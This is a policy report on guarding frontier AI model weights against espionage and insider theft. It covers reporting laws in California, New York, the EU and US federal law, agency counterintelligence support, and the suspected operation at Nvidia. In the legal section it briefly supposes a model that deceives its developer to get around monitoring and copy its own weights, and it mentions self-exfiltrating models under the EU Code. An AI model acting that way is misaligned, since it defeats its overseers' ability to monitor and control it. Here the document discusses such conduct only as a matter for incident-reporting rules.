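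Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that anyone was hired under a false identity.

The companies may also be hiring to win government work. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the hiring to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which could help sustain AI companies if their market values fall. A former agency chief can help win contracts and catch spies, so both explanations may be right. The hiring figures show that companies are spending more, but they don't measure how much harder the weights have become to steal.

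Experienced people are also scarce, and they can't protect an executive who ignores them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving colleagues a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. He said the executive may be too emotionally invested to hear a concern by the time a security officer raises it. RAND includes proactive protection of executives only at SL5, which seems too late given the reports about Jensen Huang.

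### What outsiders have checked

Outside parties verify some of OpenAI's security. The company is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants check whether a company's controls operated as described over a period of months. These checks are useful against carelessness, but they aren't designed to establish whether a state could steal the weights. OpenAI also mentions external attack tests, but its framework does not give their scope or results.

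Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reports discuss the security of model weights, so reviewers with enough access and expertise could test the company's claims about it. An outside analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

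Auditors also lack an agreed test to apply. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, developers and data-centre operators either treat AI systems like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. NIST has begun to address this with a draft on AI data-centre security, which a law firm summarised in an August 2026 alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. A common standard would let auditors compare companies, but RAND concluded from a study of industries such as nuclear power and health care that effective security regimes also need capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

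Until then, real incidents provide some of the best evidence. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

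Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The access allowed people to use a model, but nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks. However, the contractors had gone unnoticed for weeks, and Anthropic found out through something outside its own monitoring, as Google did with Ding.

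## Which laws require AI developers to guard their models and report a theft?

The law often lets an AI developer decide whether to report a suspected model theft that has hurt no one. Suppose that in December 2026, the security team at an American developer finds that an engineer has copied the weights of an unreleased model to a device it can't locate. The engineer has undisclosed ties to a foreign company. The team suspects theft but can't prove it, and nobody has been hurt. Grassley and Banks asked nine companies whether they would tell the government in a case like this.

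If the developer has signed the European Union's code of practice, it should probably report the theft to the EU AI Office by Saturday. It may have no duty to tell the US federal government unless it works with classified information or has certain defence contracts. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers wouldn't require a report, because the theft hasn't injured anybody.

### California's SB 53

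California's law, *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

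The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard of security. It also forbids misleading statements about whether the developer has followed it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework promised that nobody could copy weights without a colleague's approval, and an engineer copied them alone, the state's attorney general might have a case. But holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. They may redact details whose disclosure would weaken their security, as long as they explain in general terms what they removed and why.

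The developer would not have to report the theft itself. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a model does something such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, so an engineer taking the weights on a portable drive would not meet that definition.

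A developer may have to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the model's behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When nobody is hurt, a developer could therefore have to report a model that used deception to obtain its own weights, but would not have to report a spy who took the same file.

The developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft counts as an incident only if it has already hurt someone, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to a theft that is only dangerous.

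Fifteen days is also a long time to take to report espionage. If Google had taken 15 days to report Linwei Ding after learning of his pitch in Beijing, the report would have arrived six days after the date of his booked flight to China.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. A theft that causes neither would therefore not meet the definition in either state.

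New York's rules are stricter for incidents that qualify. The developer must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have come closer to covering the theft of a model's weights. It counted such a theft as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The change made compliance simpler for companies but removed the provision that would have been most useful against espionage.

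### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code describes how to meet these requirements, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to any of its models that are powerful enough and on the European market.

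*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. It doesn't have to name foreign intelligence services, but it must include any "other expected threat actors", and a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that foreign spies are not among them.

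The Code's definition of insiders covers both industrial spies who have infiltrated the company and AI models that copy themselves to outside systems. Anthropic's voluntary ASL-3 standard, however, excluded sophisticated insiders.

Signatories must also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, check the backgrounds of people who could gain access, and periodically test the integrity of staff. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a report explaining how its defences meet its stated goal. European officials therefore receive much of what Grassley and Banks asked for in their third question.

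The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. The five days start when the company knows, or has come to "suspect with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

That deadline is a sensible reading of the Code, but a lawyer could contest it:

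- The duty applies when the involvement of a model "led to" the breach, whereas here the model was what the engineer took. The Code's definition of exfiltration does include transfer by an "unauthorised actor", which suggests that ordinary theft counts.
- The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. The developer might say that copying a file harmed none of these. A regulator could reply that the theft of a model worth billions is serious harm to property.
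- The Code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release, but a model that the developer never intends to offer in Europe probably falls outside it.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also cites a report that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look too small for the job.

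### Federal duties that weren't written for AI

#### Telling investors

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies with shares traded in the United States to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must publish a notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. If Alphabet, Google's parent company, made the decision on Monday, its notice would be due on Friday.

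Alphabet might decide that one stolen model doesn't matter enough to a company of its size to require disclosure. A developer without publicly traded shares has no duty under securities law to disclose a theft. Because the notice is public, it could alert the thief before investigators are ready. The attorney general can delay it if publication would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. A company that wants this delay has to go to the Justice Department, which may be the main way investigators learn of a theft through securities law.

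#### Critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, would be a better fit. Covered companies will have to report significant incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred. But the duty won't take effect until CISA issues a final rule, which was due by October 2025. The rule was still under White House review on November 10, 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

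CIRCIA covers organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. AI is not one of these sectors, but information technology is, so the largest developers will probably be covered. The details of the proposed rule could still change. CISA held public meetings on it in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes them as a possible guide to the final version.

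#### Defence contracts

A standard clause in Pentagon contracts requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects sensitive defence information or a system that holds it. The clause covers copying that "may have occurred", so a suspicion can be enough. But it probably wouldn't apply to the theft of a developer's commercial weights, which are usually its own property, if they were kept on a separate network with no defence information. A similar rule for contractors across the government, which also concerns the government's sensitive information, was close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

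Companies cleared to handle classified work have the duty that best matches the senators' concern. They must promptly tell the FBI, a counterintelligence agency, about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their sites. The rule doesn't require proof, and it could cover the theft of unclassified weights because it applies to the company's sites, not only its classified projects. However, the developer might not report a theft if it decides that the engineer was helping a business rather than a government. The judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage drew much the same distinction after a trial, but a security team would have to make that judgement within days.

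Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to put the requirements into its procurement rules. The framework must address insider threats and the theft of AI systems. It covers model weights and also the methods used to develop a model, which most of the other laws leave out. Section 1512 requires a policy for securing AI within the department.

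These provisions instruct the Pentagon, and they bind a developer only when its contract includes the requirements. They could still become the strictest American security rules for AI, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet them. A developer could avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon, but that is harder for a company that has hired former intelligence officials partly to win Pentagon contracts.

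### Whom the developer must tell

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Does it require a report of the suspected theft? | Recipient and deadline if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, because nobody has been hurt | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | No, for the same reason | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
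| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Probably, if the model is meant for the European market | AI Office, by Saturday for signatories; "without undue delay" for others |
| Securities disclosure rule | Yes | Only if the company has publicly traded shares and the theft is material | The public, four business days after that decision |
| CIRCIA | No, awaiting a final rule | Probably would for a large developer | CISA, 72 hours |
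| Pentagon contract clause | Yes | Only if the theft affected defence information or systems that hold it | Pentagon, by Thursday |
| Rule for cleared contractors | Yes | Probably, if the company thinks it may be espionage | FBI, promptly |
| Defence authorization act, section 1513 | Yes, as an instruction to the Pentagon | Not by itself | Depends on future contract terms |

### What the laws miss

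The physical-harm threshold in the California and New York laws works badly for stolen weights, although it is understandable in laws written to prevent disasters. A foreign government could use a stolen model for years to plan cyberattacks without anyone tracing an injury back to the theft. By the time the developer learned that someone had been hurt, its report would be of little use to an investigator. California's first annual summary of incidents, due on January 1, 2027, could truthfully list no thefts of weights even if several had taken place.

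Stolen methods are even less likely to be reported. The state laws' provisions on theft refer only to weights, so they would not have covered the designs that Ding took from Google, even if someone had been injured. The EU's definition extends to a model's "associated assets", which might include its decryption keys but probably not a training technique that an engineer has memorised. The securities rule could cover a method taken from a company's systems, but it is much harder to apply to one revealed in conversation.

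The reports also often go to agencies that don't investigate espionage. California's emergency office and attorney general may forward reports to the federal government but don't have to, and New York's financial regulator has similar discretion. CISA helps organisations defend their networks and can pass information on, but it doesn't run counterintelligence investigations. If only the AI Office were told about Monday's theft, European officials would know about a possible loss of American technology before the FBI did.

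The Code lets a company redact its general report on a model where national security laws require it, but allows redactions to incident reports only to comply with other EU law. If US authorities ordered an American developer to keep an investigation secret, the developer would have no obvious way under the Code to obey them and still report in full.

California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they tell a federal authority that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on the security team could therefore report that the company had ignored its published rules on protecting model weights. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk.

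### Would a federal override change anything?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and the federal government may sue states as part of that effort. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law takes precedence or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

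Overriding the state laws would have little effect on the reporting of espionage, because they don't require developers to report an ordinary theft. The greater loss would be the requirement to publish security frameworks and the penalties for ignoring them. The order doesn't affect the EU's rules, the securities rule or defence contracts.

California and New York can also let developers meet each state's reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least about as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports. No such federal standard existed when Davis Polk reviewed New York's act after its signing in March 2026.

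### Should there be a federal duty to report?

The federal government has come close to requiring regular security reports from AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report who possessed the weights and how they were protected. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for regular reporting in 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The rule would have required companies to report on their defences, but not to alert the government when those defences failed.

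Other proposals have been milder. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to create a database where companies could voluntarily report AI security incidents and near misses. Banks's May 2026 letter to officials only asked questions about immediate reporting, but it points to a simple rule under which a frontier developer that reasonably believes someone has taken its weights would have to tell the FBI within 72 hours.

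#### Liability

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. Customers or shareholders could sue, and a regulator could use the report to show that the company broke its own security framework. In CIRCIA, Congress barred lawsuits based solely on a company having submitted a report. The European Commission similarly says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

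An older American law protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, but it doesn't require them to report incidents, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it only temporarily. In November 2026, infrastructure associations were urging Congress to renew it for ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). A reporting requirement should therefore include its own legal protection rather than rely on one that might expire. Companies should be protected for reporting a theft but should remain liable for negligence that allowed it.

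#### Leaks

A government file on how people steal from AI companies would itself be a target. This worry is realistic, since the US government disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials could also leak the report to the press, or it could reach a competitor.

A first report doesn't need to contain much. California's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The FBI needs to know that there is something to investigate, and can collect the sensitive details in person. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and a federal law could do the same.

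#### Over-reporting

Companies already complain about having to report one incident several times. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a panel told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements.

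This is a good argument against adding another form, but it is weak against a narrow reporting duty for frontier developers. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations, whereas perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models. Even if each reported several false alarms a year, the FBI could read them all.

A duty to report suspicions could discourage AI developers from looking for them, because a developer that monitors its staff less has less to report. A developer might also report an innocent employee with a foreign connection as a precaution. Requiring specific evidence of unauthorised copying would help protect such employees, since a person's background alone would not be enough to justify a report. To stop developers from avoiding monitoring, Congress would also need to set a minimum standard for it, which would be a much bigger step than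 a 72-hour reporting deadline.

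## What do intelligence and law-enforcement agencies do for AI companies, and ask of them?

US agencies offer AI companies warnings, advice and technical help against foreign spies, and companies are mostly free to decline. In return, the agencies want companies to report suspicions early, keep the evidence and stay quiet about what they learn. This arrangement works reasonably well once a company has found a thief, but much worse when only the government knows about a spy, because the officials who know may not be free to tell the company.

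### How a company and an agency deal with each other

Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, describes in a video for companies how foreign intelligence officers approach employees through AI-generated personas and online consulting companies. The law firm Steptoe has summarised the video. The officers begin with harmless tasks and later ask for company secrets. They might, for example, first offer an engineer at an AI developer money for a short paper on industry trends. Others get hired as remote workers under stolen identities, with an accomplice in the United States providing the computer.

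If the engineer tells the company's security team, the team can call the nearest FBI field office. An agent there may recognise the persona from another company's case, something the developer could not do alone. The agent will want the messages and the names of any colleagues who received similar ones. Steptoe advises companies to consider this kind of contact because they get help in real time and can show that they cooperated.

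The government usually initiates a defensive briefing. An FBI agent warns someone that a foreign intelligence service is interested in them, and may name the person to avoid. The agent often can't explain how the FBI knows and may ask the listener not to repeat the warning. A chief executive might then have to drop a business contact without telling the sales team why.

Threat indicators, the technical traces of an attack, are easier to share. Examples include an internet address, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, or the payment details behind a group of fraudulent accounts. A company's software can block a known address within minutes, and the company doesn't need to know how an agency found it. Indicators help against hacking and to some extent against distillation, but they are of little use against a spy who befriends an employee.

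A few employees can hold security clearances to receive more sensitive warnings, but an agency has to sponsor each person. A cleared security chief might learn that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a particular team and not be allowed to tell the team's manager. Agencies can also give a one-time classified briefing to someone without a clearance, as they did for state election officials in 2018.

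If the company believes someone has committed a crime, it can refer the case to the FBI or federal prosecutors. The FBI can move quickly. Agents searched Linwei Ding's home eight days after Google learned of his pitch in Beijing. But the company gives up some control. Investigators may want to leave a suspect in place to see whom he contacts, while the company wants him out of the building. If the case goes to trial, defence lawyers may attack the company's security in open court, as Ding's did. Once prosecutors obtain a subpoena or a search warrant, the company has to cooperate.

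### What each agency offers

| Body | What it offers an AI company | What it wants from the company | Is taking part voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Warnings, advice and criminal investigations | Early reports, logs and interviews with staff | Yes, until a subpoena or warrant |
| NSA | Security guidance; free threat intelligence and network protection for companies that do defence work | Information about attacks | Yes |
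| NCSC | Public bulletins and advice | Better precautions inside the company | Yes |
| Air Force Office of Special Investigations | Agents who visit start-ups, laboratories and investors | Reports of suspicious approaches | Yes, apart from duties in defence contracts |
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Tests of models and security guidelines | Access to models, sometimes before release | Yes, by agreement |
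| Super Intelligence Force | No announced service against espionage | Unclear | Unclear |

The NSA knows more than any company about how foreign hackers work. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023. The following year the centre and its partners published advice on running AI systems securely, which included isolating the storage of model weights. The NSA's free services are for companies that have Pentagon contracts or handle non-public Pentagon information. A developer with a defence contract can therefore get more help than a start-up without one, even if the start-up's methods are just as valuable to a spy.

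NCSC mostly publishes warnings. A bulletin it led with American and Canadian partners warned that foreign adversaries use international pitch competitions to get at start-ups' technology and staff, according to Brading in *New bulletin warns startups of foreign threats, AFOSI says*. Such a bulletin can reach thousands of founders cheaply, but they can't learn from it whether a particular investor works for a foreign intelligence service.

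Military investigators offer more personal contact. In 2020 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations started a programme called SPARTAN CITADEL, which put special units in eight technology hubs, including Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin. *From the Valley to the Battlefield*, the office's own account by Brading, describes agents working in start-up incubators, university laboratories and companies backed by venture capital. The agents don't limit themselves to the Air Force's suppliers because, one of them explained, an enemy might one day use a technology against American forces even if the American military had never bought it. The account gives no figure for the thefts the programme has prevented.

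The Commerce Department's centre can find weaknesses in a model that a spy might exploit. In 2025 OpenAI said that the centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This work helps secure products, but it doesn't include watching for spies among the developer's staff.

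The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton's office also oversees the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, so he is well placed to coordinate warnings to AI companies. The task force doesn't appear to have announced that it will do so.

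### The July 2026 hearing

Four former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI developers. They argued that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The hearing was about new threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks, but much of the discussion turned to AI companies.

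Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. He wanted officials to rethink counterintelligence because the government no longer holds all the secrets worth stealing. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies.

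Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies were now important targets. He expected AI to help detect human spying as well as hacking, and he wanted much tougher enforcement against chip smuggling. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, added that many individual states were poorly equipped to track or respond to Chinese spying.

Three of the witnesses had served three different presidents, which makes their agreement more convincing. But as former officials they could not say much in public about current cases, and "more resources" is easy to request. Defense One pointed out a more specific gap between the protection of quantum research and that of AI. Recent executive orders on quantum computing assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. The White House has told national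 security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but it has not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework. A similar order for AI wouldn't fund more agents, but it could settle which agency is responsible when a developer needs help.

### Does information flow only one way?

In November, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies. Some executives replied that the help was often one-sided.

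The two accounts are compatible. An agent may give a founder sound general advice, leave with specific information about a suspicious investor, and never follow up, perhaps because the tip became part of an investigation. In describing its programme, the Air Force says that findings from Silicon Valley feed into congressional briefings and Pentagon policy. This is a good use of the information, but it doesn't help the founder who supplied it.

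The complaint dates back to at least 2017, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the government's attempts to work with companies on counterintelligence were based on too narrow a view of the task (ITIF, 2017).

Agencies have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed warning can expose an informant or a wiretap, and officials may not want to give one company an advantage over its competitors. But they could still tell companies more about what came of their reports. A message such as "we looked into this and you should stop dealing with him" reveals very little about sources and would give the company a reason to report the next approach.

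Companies also know things that agencies don't. The Cipher Brief describes a researcher at a large company who resigned, saying she needed to help family in China. The company monitored her more closely before she left and found that she had been in regular contact with Chinese government agents and had been taking sensitive information. The account names neither her nor the company, so it is hard to check. If it is accurate, the company discovered something the government had either missed or not passed on.

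### Who knew about the suspected operation at Nvidia?

The US government knew about the suspected operation well before Nvidia's shareholders did. The Megaspeed executive met Jensen Huang several times while she was under American surveillance, according to reporting summarised by Revell (2026) in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Frank Figliuzzi (2026) writes in *The Nvidia Honeypot* that President Trump was briefed on the threat around November 2025. Figliuzzi used to lead counterintelligence at the FBI, but he was relying on press reports here.

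In late March 2026, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, wrote a memo stating that intelligence services had identified the executive as a Chinese spy. Jan Goldman, a former intelligence official who now teaches at The Citadel, describes the memo in The Conversation's *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026). If these dates are right, the president and Rubio both knew of the suspicion before the executive asked Huang for a job in May.

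There is no public evidence that anyone warned Huang or Nvidia. The directors seem not to have known, since the board opened its investigation only after the New York Times published its report. An official could have warned Huang alone and in secret, but Huang has disputed that she was an asset.

Julia Curlee (2026), a former CIA officer, wrote that when a foreign service targets an American, the FBI normally interviews the person, takes their devices and assesses the damage. By her account, Huang said the FBI had never questioned him, and Nvidia still had his phone and laptop in early December. She concluded that someone must have ordered the FBI not to look.

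The evidence doesn't fully support that. Before October 29, the FBI had an obvious reason to stay away from Huang, because he might have alerted the executive to the surveillance. That reason became much weaker once newspapers reported the story. If the FBI still hadn't examined his devices five weeks later, understaffing, a slow investigation or a political instruction could each explain it.

The FBI handled a similar problem differently in about 2015, when it gave Eric Swalwell, a California congressman, a defensive briefing about a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign. He cut off contact with her, Axios reported in 2020. By warning him, the FBI probably lost a chance to watch her, but it ended her access to him.

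Goldman reasonably complains that Congress has focused on Nvidia and paid too little attention to the agencies. The Commerce Department has taken most of the blame within the government, but counterespionage is mainly the job of the FBI and the CIA. A committee could ask both agencies, in closed session, who decided whether to warn Nvidia and why.

### The case for stronger corporate counterintelligence

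In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026), the law professors Ashley Deeks and Kristen Eichensehr say Congress should find out whether there are "other Nvidias", meaning key companies that are at risk of espionage and don't know it. They also want Congress to push the executive branch and the companies to improve their defences.

The agencies focus on companies that don't know they are at risk, and questions from Congress may not reveal which companies these are. A company that hasn't noticed a spy can answer every question in a senator's letter honestly and still sound safe. To find such a company, Congress would have to compare what the agencies know with what the company knows. The intelligence committees could ask the FBI for a list of the important technology companies that foreign services are targeting, and whether anyone has told each of them.

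The agencies also have good reason to press the companies. An earlier Lawfare article argued that most businesses aren't organised to deal with intelligence threats, which cut across departments such as finance, human resources, legal and security. Ding's case fits this description, because nobody at Google put its badge records and network logs together until after he had pitched his company in public.

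Gonawela (2026) argues in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* that companies at the centre of US-China competition should treat both the protection of executives, including the chief executive, and planning for their sudden departure as national security issues.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, testified to the House Intelligence Committee at a separate hearing. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he argued that much of the country's most sensitive technology used to be in government laboratories and classified programmes, but private companies now hold a great deal of it. Chinese intelligence has followed the technology into those companies, and he thinks American counterintelligence should do the same.

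Feith describes a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which a company's technology becomes valuable enough to attract a foreign intelligence service. A start-up can cross it within months, when a prototype suddenly works. The US government has no systematic way of noticing when this happens, and often finds out only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

Feith proposes that once a company crosses the threshold, the government should offer it better threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, a voluntary security assessment, and help with insider threats and foreign investors. The company would take on stronger duties later, if it received classified information or sensitive contracts. The intelligence agencies would lead the effort to identify these companies, together with the FBI and several departments.

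One proposal is a lasting "security compact" with frontier developers. The government would provide classified intelligence, help with vetting staff and a fast response to incidents. The companies would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. Help with vetting may be the most valuable part, because it would fill a gap in the companies' own background checks.

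The threshold matters less for OpenAI or Google, which crossed it years ago. It would help most with less prominent companies such as Mercor, the training-data supplier that hackers breached in April. But Feith does not say how officials would recognise that a company had crossed it. For AI, they could start with measurable signs, such as how much computing power a company uses for training or whether it supplies several frontier developers, although these two signs would miss a breakthrough in a small laboratory.

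### Would it work?

The most immediate obstacle is a shortage of people. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported in October that the FBI's counterintelligence squads had suffered deep cuts because President Trump and FBI director Kash Patel had put violent crime and immigration first. A named contact is of little use to a start-up if the agent has no time to return its calls. AI companies are adding to the shortage by hiring from the same small pool of experienced people, often for far more than the government pays. Feith's plan would need Congress to fund agents and keep the FBI from moving them to other work.

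Secrecy is a harder problem to solve, though officials could reduce it. A written rule already requires American intelligence agencies to warn people when they learn that someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. Officials can waive this duty, for instance to protect a source, but they must record the decision. No similar public rule seems to cover the targets of espionage. Under such a rule, the FBI could still keep a surveillance operation secret, but only if a senior official decided that secrecy was worth the risk to the company. Congress could later ask to see the reasons.

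Companies also have reasons to distrust the government. The FBI can investigate a developer, the Commerce Department can restrict what it sells, and the Pentagon may be deciding whether to buy from it. In June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A security chief may reasonably wonder whether reporting a suspicious employee will bring help or another restriction. Feith's offer of voluntary help first is a sensible response, but he also wants counterintelligence built into any federal framework for frontier AI. Some companies will refuse the help if they expect it to turn into regulation.

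The distrust is mutual, especially since Nvidia's general counsel admitted telling Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS. Written terms for each briefing would reassure both sides by setting out who may hear the information and what the agency may do with anything the company says in return.

Overreaction is also a risk. In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argue that responses to the Nvidia allegations must rest on evidence. They caution that the allegations and local opposition to data centres, which some people have linked to Chinese influence, are not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign. A search for "other Nvidias" could easily turn into suspicion of anyone with Chinese friends or customers. Deeks and Eichensehr's proposal is safer if Congress starts with cases in which an agency already has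 evidence.

### How Britain does it

Britain gives companies a more obvious place to ask for advice. The National Protective Security Authority, set up in 2023, is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, but it has a public website and deals openly with businesses. It and the National Cyber Security Centre publish free guidance for technology start-ups, which tells founders to make someone at board level responsible for security and to check investors before sharing secrets with them. The authority also runs a campaign that teaches people to recognise spies who pose as recruiters online. In 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain this way.

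Companies generally don't have to use the authority's advice. MI5 can't arrest or prosecute anyone and doesn't regulate AI companies, so a British founder may find it easier to call MI5 than an American founder would find it to call the FBI. But MI5 is not fully separate from law enforcement and regulation, because it works closely with the police and advises ministers on foreign investments.

The British model would not have solved the problem at Nvidia, because MI5 also has to choose between warning a target and protecting an operation. There is also no good public evidence that the authority's advice has reduced theft. The model's main advantage is that a small company knows whom to call. NCSC is the closest American equivalent and already publishes similar advice, but it would need more staff and a more certain future to answer those calls itself.

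## How do export controls on chips and cloud computing fit with counterespionage?

Export controls limit the chips that a foreign government could use to run a stolen AI model, and the people who enforce them sometimes come across suspected spies. For example, the surveillance that revealed the Megaspeed executive's relationship with Jensen Huang was part of a chip-smuggling investigation, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But the controls also give foreign governments another reason to spy on American companies.

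### Which chips need a licence for China

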